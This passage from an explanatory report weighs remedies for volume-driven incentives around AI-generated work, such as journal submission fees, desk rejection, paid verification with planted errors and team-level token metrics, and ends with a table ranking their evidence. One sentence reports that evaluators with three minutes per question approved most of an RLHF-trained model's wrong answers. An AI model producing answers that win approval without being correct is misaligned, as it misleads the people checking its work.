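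Submission fees are already common at leading economics journals. Fourie (2026), in *The Price of Submission*, looked at 500 ranked journals in July 2026 and found that 22.6% charged a fee, including 68% of the top 50 but only 2% of the bottom 50. Waiting for a decision also discourages submissions, so a journal with slow reviews needs a smaller fee to limit them.

A fee at one journal may only move refereeing to other journals. Suppose each journal uses two referees and an author tries four journals before a paper is accepted. The paper then needs eight referee reports. If a fee makes the author skip the first journal and add another at the end, the total is still eight. Fourie concludes that a fee reduces total demand for referees only if authors give up, try fewer journals or switch to journals that ask for fewer reports.

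Editors can also reject papers without sending them to reviewers. Unlike a cap or a fee, this depends on the paper itself, so it doesn't punish authors for being prolific or poor. Suppose 20 of 100 submissions are good, and an editor rejects 70% of the weak ones and, by mistake, 10% of the good ones. Two good papers are lost, but reviewers receive 42 papers instead of 100, and the share of good ones rises from 20% to 43%.

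*Organization Science* already rejects most submissions with heavy AI use this way. But editors still have to look at every submission, and a rejection that carries no penalty for the author won't stop the next one. Bichler and Gopal suggest matching the screening to the mix of papers a journal receives. If it receives three times as many sound but trivial papers as flawed ones, better screening for significance is worth roughly three times as much as better screening for errors, before some adjustments.

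### Paying people to check

A bonus for volume would be much safer if employers could also measure checking and pay for it, because workers would no longer lose income when they slowed down to check. The experiment with bonuses for originality suggests that rewards can change how people treat AI text, but it didn't measure checking.

Paying reviewers for each error they find rewards volume again, because they can raise the count by reporting trivial faults. A manager could instead plant known errors in some documents and reward reviewers for the share they catch. This works well only with many planted errors, because a reviewer who catches 16 out of 20 might have a true catch rate anywhere from about 58% to 92%.

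Paying reviewers for accuracy doesn't make up for giving them too little time. In the earlier RLHF experiment, evaluators with three minutes per question approved most of the trained model's wrong answers, even though they earned more for judging correctly.

A reward for checking can also lower quality by making delegation more attractive. In Huang and colleagues' main example, a worker succeeds at 75% of tasks by hand and the AI succeeds at 65%. Suppose the reward persuades the worker to delegate and check, and the worker catches 30% of the AI's errors. The worker redoes those tasks by hand and gets three quarters of them right, so the success rate becomes 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.3 × 0.75, or about 73%. The employer would pay extra for slightly worse work, though it might still gain if the worker saved enough effort.

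### What counts are still good for

Some throughput measures are worth keeping. At the company that doubled its output, the number of PRs per reviewer showed that review had become a bottleneck. Counts can also show whether people have started using a tool. Conaway notes that about 30% of developers in a DORA survey trusted AI's output little or not at all, so some encouragement to use it may be necessary. He adds that high token use can identify skilled users who could teach their colleagues, although a leaderboard may lead people to keep their best methods to themselves.

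Counts may be harder to bias than managers' impressions. A merged pull request counts the same whoever wrote it, while an impression can depend on who is likeable or speaks up in meetings. But a manager can still bias a count by giving one person easier tasks. There is little direct evidence on which method is fairer for AI-assisted work.

On behalf of DORA, Conaway advises against scoring individuals, which he calls harmful, and suggests measuring token use by team, application or use case. He also calls company-wide totals meaningless, which goes too far, since Uber learned from such a total that it had spent a year's AI budget in four months. Measuring by team does give people less reason to pad their token use, because someone in a team of eight who doubles their own use raises the team's total by only an eighth.

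The experts SHRM consulted gave similar advice, speaking for themselves rather than for SHRM. Dustin Snyder, a workforce consultant, would leave AI use out of performance reviews, set people an outcome and let them choose the method. Daniel Zhao, chief economist at the job-review site Glassdoor, prefers competitions for the best use of AI, because usage leaderboards teach colleagues little. The advice fits the evidence on leaderboards, but nobody in the article reports having tested it.

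### Which remedies have the best evidence?

The table lists the stronger evidence first. The relaxed query target is the only entry with a comparison between people who had the same AI tool but worked under different rules.

| Remedy | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weaken or drop a volume target | Comparison of 42 branches, for tool use rather than finished work | Slower adoption, perhaps less useful work |
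| Reject without review | One journal's records show editors filtering out many AI-heavy papers, but not how many good ones they lost | Editors' time, mistaken rejections |
| Reward verification | Experiments show that rewards change how people use AI, but none measured checking | Measuring the checks, more delegation |
| Cap submissions | One month of data, in which the total rose | Delays for honest prolific authors |
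| Charge fees | A survey of existing fees, plus theory | Shuts out authors who cannot pay |
| Ignore polish | Theory, plus an experiment showing that editing raises ratings | Less accurate selection |
| Audit with penalties | Theory, plus a ban whose effect is unknown | Auditors' time, bad luck for careful workers |
| Require disclosure or sign-off | Theory for disclosure, little for sign-off | Unfair discounting of good AI work, empty signatures |
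| Pair counts with later outcomes | Expert advice and company practice | Delay, and a second measure to game |
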